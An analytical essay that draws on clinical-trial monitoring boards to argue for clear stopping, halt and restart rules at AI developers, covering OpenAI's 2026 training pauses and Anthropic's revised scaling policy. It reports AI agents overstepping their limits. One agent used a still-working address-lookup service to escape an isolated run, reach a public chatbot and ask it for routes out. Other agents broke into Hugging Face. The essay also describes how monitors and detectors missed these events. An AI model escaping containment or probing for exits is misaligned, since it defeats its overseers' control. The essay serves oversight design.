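Early results have to be overwhelming to stop a clinical trial because they rest on few patients. Boards often accept weaker evidence when it shows harm than when it shows benefit. For the same reason, a company should roll back a model on weak evidence when a fault would do far more damage than a rollback.

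In April 1989 the board of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial recommended stopping two of the three drugs under study, encainide and flecainide, even though most experts believed such drugs helped. In the 1980s doctors commonly gave them to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. After an average of ten months, 33 of the 730 patients on the two drugs had died of an irregular heartbeat or suffered a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 of the 725 on a placebo. If the drugs had made no difference, the chance of a split at least this bad for them would have been about 1 in 7,000. Individual doctors could hardly have noticed the harm, since each saw only a few deaths, in patients who were already likely to die. The trial of the third drug continued until 1991, when that drug also proved harmful.

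Nobody has randomly assigned trials to have a board or not, so the evidence for boards comes from cases like this one. Boards also have a drawback, because trials stopped early for an apparent benefit tend to exaggerate that benefit. Dirk Bassler and colleagues (2010) compared 91 such trials with 424 similar trials that did not stop early. In the trials that stopped early, the ratio of risk with treatment to risk without it was on average 29 percent lower. At that rate, a treatment that really cuts a risk by 20 percent would appear to cut it by 43 percent. This happens because results are more likely to cross a stopping boundary when chance moves them toward it. For the same reason, a company that rolls back a model when complaints peak will probably overestimate how bad the model was.

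A board can usually only recommend, and the trial's sponsor makes the final decision. But a sponsor that ignored its board's advice would have to justify this to regulators and ethics committees.

### Early plans for AI models

In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, adapted ideas from cybersecurity to propose what a developer should do if a model turns out to be dangerous after release. The developer could block certain users, limit how often people can use the model, remove features such as access to tools, prohibit some uses, or shut the model down. The plan's four stages are preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery.

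They recommended that developers keep control of access to their models, create teams for such corrections, and tell business customers in advance that corrections may happen. The plan does not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot take back the copies. The plan also focuses on released models, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing.

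Companies were by then adopting if-then commitments, under which a company must have certain protections or stop if its model can do a certain dangerous thing. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to protections at each one, and be prepared to pause if those protections are missing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

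OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. The company does not release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model with "Critical" capability needs sufficient safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject its advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leaders' decisions. Peters's *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* reported that the committee gained the authority to delay launches in 2024. The committee is less independent than a clinical board because its members also sit on OpenAI's board.

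Most if-then commitments concern what a model can do, such as help someone carry out a cyberattack. They do not cover a chatbot that flatters people or a coding tool that forgets its plan. OpenAI's 2025 commitment to block launches based on qualitative signals could cover both, but it sets no threshold for doing so.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this unilateral commitment. The new version separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. In it, Anthropic also promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals.

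Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. A single company probably could not meet some of the strictest security requirements. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. If careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would determine how fast the field moved. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping its own training would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead.

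Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft, told the magazine that he understood the change but saw it as more evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He worried that without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm. NASA came to accept burned O-rings in the same way.

Uncertainty in the tests is a weak reason to give up a stopping rule. Clinical boards also work with ambiguous data, so they decide beforehand how much evidence is enough. The argument about competitors is stronger, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise. A commitment to pause matters mainly when pausing would hurt the company, so a commitment that lapses under competitive pressure gives little protection. In the policy's favor, Anthropic made the change openly, so outsiders could see which standard it had abandoned.

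### What triggered OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI made no general promise to pause for misbehavior, yet it stopped some of its most important work twice in 2026. It disclosed the first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). Condon (2026) dates that pause to July in the Associated Press story *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

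| | Pause announced in August | Pause announced in September |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence that a model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks | An agent in an isolated training run reached an outside chatbot |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models, until 1 October |
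| Work required | Stronger isolation, attack testing and wider monitoring | Proof that the gap was closed, and more attack testing |
| Who ordered and lifted it | OpenAI, with no person named | OpenAI, with no person named |

In August OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence that the model was behaving as intended. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. Many tasks involving Astra stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

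The September incident began on the 20th with a harmless task. An agent had to identify the author of a blog post from clues, using an offline copy of the web. When its search tool failed, it found that the service that looks up internet addresses still worked, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the agent first got the chatbot to name the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions, four of them about how to search the web, fetch websites or find another way out.

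OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). The delay was partly because staff were unsure whether they should stop it (Cornelißen, *OpenAI stoppt erneut*, 2026). OpenAI has a 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts. Either staff missed that deadline by about two hours, or the rule apparently did not cover a model reaching the internet from a closed environment.

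The broader pause was a better response. OpenAI explained that its safety case, the structured argument that the run was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company said it stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided to pause" the rest. A false assumption is a useful trigger for a pause because people can agree that it is false without agreeing on how much harm will follow. Under the same rule, NASA would have stopped flying the shuttle after the first burned O-ring in 1981, because the design assumed that hot gas would not reach the rings.

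### Who could restart the work

The published accounts do not show whether an individual engineer could have ordered either pause. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leaders make the main decisions, and the committee's known power is over launches, which may not include training. No outside body had to approve the restart. Zinner asks whether a company that has just lost control of a model should decide on its own when to try again.

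An earlier restart gives some grounds for that concern. Before restoring limited access to the internal model it had halted for unauthorized actions, OpenAI tested new safeguards by replaying a small set of the model's past failures. It judged the failures that the safeguards missed to be of low severity. The essay *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* objects that OpenAI had not published what the safeguards had to achieve. It also calls the framework's condition for resuming work on a "Critical" model circular, because the condition requires safeguards that meet a Critical standard but does not define that standard.

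The September conditions were more specific, since engineers can check whether a particular gap is closed. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers and ended the pause on 1 October. According to TechSpot, OpenAI planned to start a new training run instead of continuing to train the model involved. This was sensible because a model trained while the gap was open might have learned to look for others. But "additional red-teaming", in which people or models try to break the defenses, is a clear condition only if someone sets a passing score.

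OpenAI said it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Outsiders could judge that decision more easily if they knew what standard the model had to meet.

### A halt within 35 seconds

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company now controls a model from training to release. 日本時事新聞 describes three stages, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

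| Stage | Use | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in closed environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Training for good behavior, automatic filters, monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by the public | The same training and filters, plus investigations after the fact |

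At these reviews, a model that raises doubts does not move forward by default. Before release, staff also look again at alerts from internal use, so they can still catch a weak signal that was passed over earlier. The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and the board's committee oversees them. The reviewers are mostly internal, so the arrangement is closer to a company's quality department than to a clinical board.

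The new halt system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, connects all of the company's research work with its models. It stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself fails. Because it acts in the shared infrastructure, it works even if a researcher's program has no off switch. This matters because a single research project can use 10,000 agents, as one on a famous mathematics problem did. Engineers are trying to remove the remaining delay, which comes from stored permissions.

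This fixes a weakness, since OpenAI took days to find and stop every version of the model family involved in the Hugging Face break-in. But the 35 seconds begin only after a person decides to stop the models or an automatic rule triggers the stop. On 20 September, that decision took two and a half hours. OpenAI has added an automatic stop for any model that reaches the internet from research, which removes the human decision in that case. Someone would still have had to recognize the agents' message board in June as a problem, unless a separate rule covered it.

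OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would put the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as NASA's readiness reviews did before the night of the Challenger teleconference. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so they are not yet a firm requirement.

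### Objections to stopping rules

Staff who tire of frequent alarms may narrow them and miss a real fault. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI had a detector for suspicious address lookups, but that it excluded the environment the agent escaped from in September. Toyota avoids much of this problem because the first response to a pull of the cord is quick and does not stop the line. An AI company could similarly freeze one run and save its records while an engineer looks at it, and reserve a wider halt for cases the engineer cannot explain.

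Someone with stop authority might use it to win an argument or avoid blame. This risk grows with the number of people who have it. If each of 200 employees misused it once in ten years, the company would average 20 unjustified stops a year. If only ten on-call staff had it and misused it at the same rate, the average would be one a year. Having stops expire after a day unless a second person confirms them would also limit the damage. Deepwater Horizon suggests that people's failure to use their stop authority deserves at least as much attention as misuse.

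Organizations also tend to relax limits that become inconvenient. Lawrence Mulloy waived the shuttle's launch constraint six times in a row. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements," as quoted by AiNews. A fixed limit can be wrong, so a company needs some way to change it. In clinical trials, investigators who want to change the plan should do so without seeing the results for each group. A company could likewise forbid changes to a threshold while a stop is in force, and publish any change before the next model reaches testing.

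When a rule depends on a number, people have a reason to improve the number without fixing the problem. A team can protect its error budget by choosing an easy target or by not counting some failures. AI training can have the same effect without anyone intending it. If a developer rewards a model for a good sycophancy score, the model may learn to score well without becoming less sycophantic. In a December proposal for shared limits, OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026)). Perplexity alone would be a poor trigger, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without improving its predictions of text. A company can keep some tests out of training and let staff stop a model that passes every test but behaves strangely.

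Competitors may gain from any pause. In August, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models while its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI's proposal for shared limits would reduce the competitive disadvantage, but it leaves the exact threshold open. Government help looked unlikely in September, when President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reported. Companies that coordinate by themselves also face legal risk. TechSpot links the two companies' calls for a slowdown to an antitrust lawsuit.

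This is a serious objection to long pauses in training, but most of the stops in these cases would have been small. OpenAI could have ended one test run on 27 June, or postponed one GPT-4o update for a week, without giving rivals a meaningful lead.

Withdrawing a model can also hurt people who rely on it. Businesses may have built products around a particular version, and some people are emotionally attached to one. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and OpenAI soon restored the old model for paying customers. If a fault does harm slowly, a company can give users notice and help them switch to another model. If the fault is urgent, the company can start with the narrower measures that O'Brien and his colleagues listed, such as removing a feature. Users' attachment is a reason to withdraw a model carefully, but it can't settle whether to withdraw a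 model whose fault is that it encourages attachment.

### What a usable rule contains

A rule that works under pressure needs five elements. The table gives an invented rule for a test like the one OpenAI's staff examined in June 2026, where AI agents were supposed to work alone in a closed network.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An agent contacts another agent or reaches any system outside its own environment |
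| Named holder of authority | The on-call engineer stops all runs of the test, without asking the research team |
| Safe fallback | The agents stop, their credentials no longer work, and the records remain |
| Deadline for review | Within 24 hours, a safety lead from another team reads the records and decides what must change |
| Burden of proof for restarting | The research team shows why the breach happened and that it no longer works |

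A tired engineer on a Saturday can tell whether the trigger has been met without judging whether the behavior is dangerous. The engineer on call on 27 June could have applied it, because staff had already found the message board. If the messages had been harmless, the rule would have produced a false alarm and delayed one test by about a day.

The fallback for a released model needs more preparation. To avoid a rollback like Knight Capital's, a company should test the return to an older version, with its instructions and tools, before releasing the new one. If no older version is good enough, the fallback may be to switch off a feature.

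A deadline for reviewing warnings protects both the people who raise them and the project team, because without one a reviewer can leave a warning open while the system runs, as at Uber, or leave a harmless project stopped until its team gives up. If nobody decides in time, the stop should remain in force and the question should go to a more senior person, so that delay never counts as permission to continue.

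Restarting a system should require stronger evidence than stopping it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme of this kind with two thresholds. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* cites it as the closest thing to a published standard, although the scheme does not define adequate safeguards for each danger. A gap between the thresholds also keeps a system from stopping and starting repeatedly. For example, a company that withdraws a model when 6 percent of its answers are bad might require a rate below 4 percent before bringing the model back.

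Checking that a rare fault has been fixed takes many tests. Suppose an agent escapes in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and engineers make a repair that does nothing. The chance that 100 new runs all go well is still 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. It would take about 3,000 runs to bring the chance of them all going well down to 5 percent. Replaying a small set of old failures can show that a known escape route is closed, but it is weak evidence of how often the model will find a new one. If 3,000 runs are impractical, the team needs something else to rely on, such as a demonstrated cause or a second barrier that works even when the repair fails.
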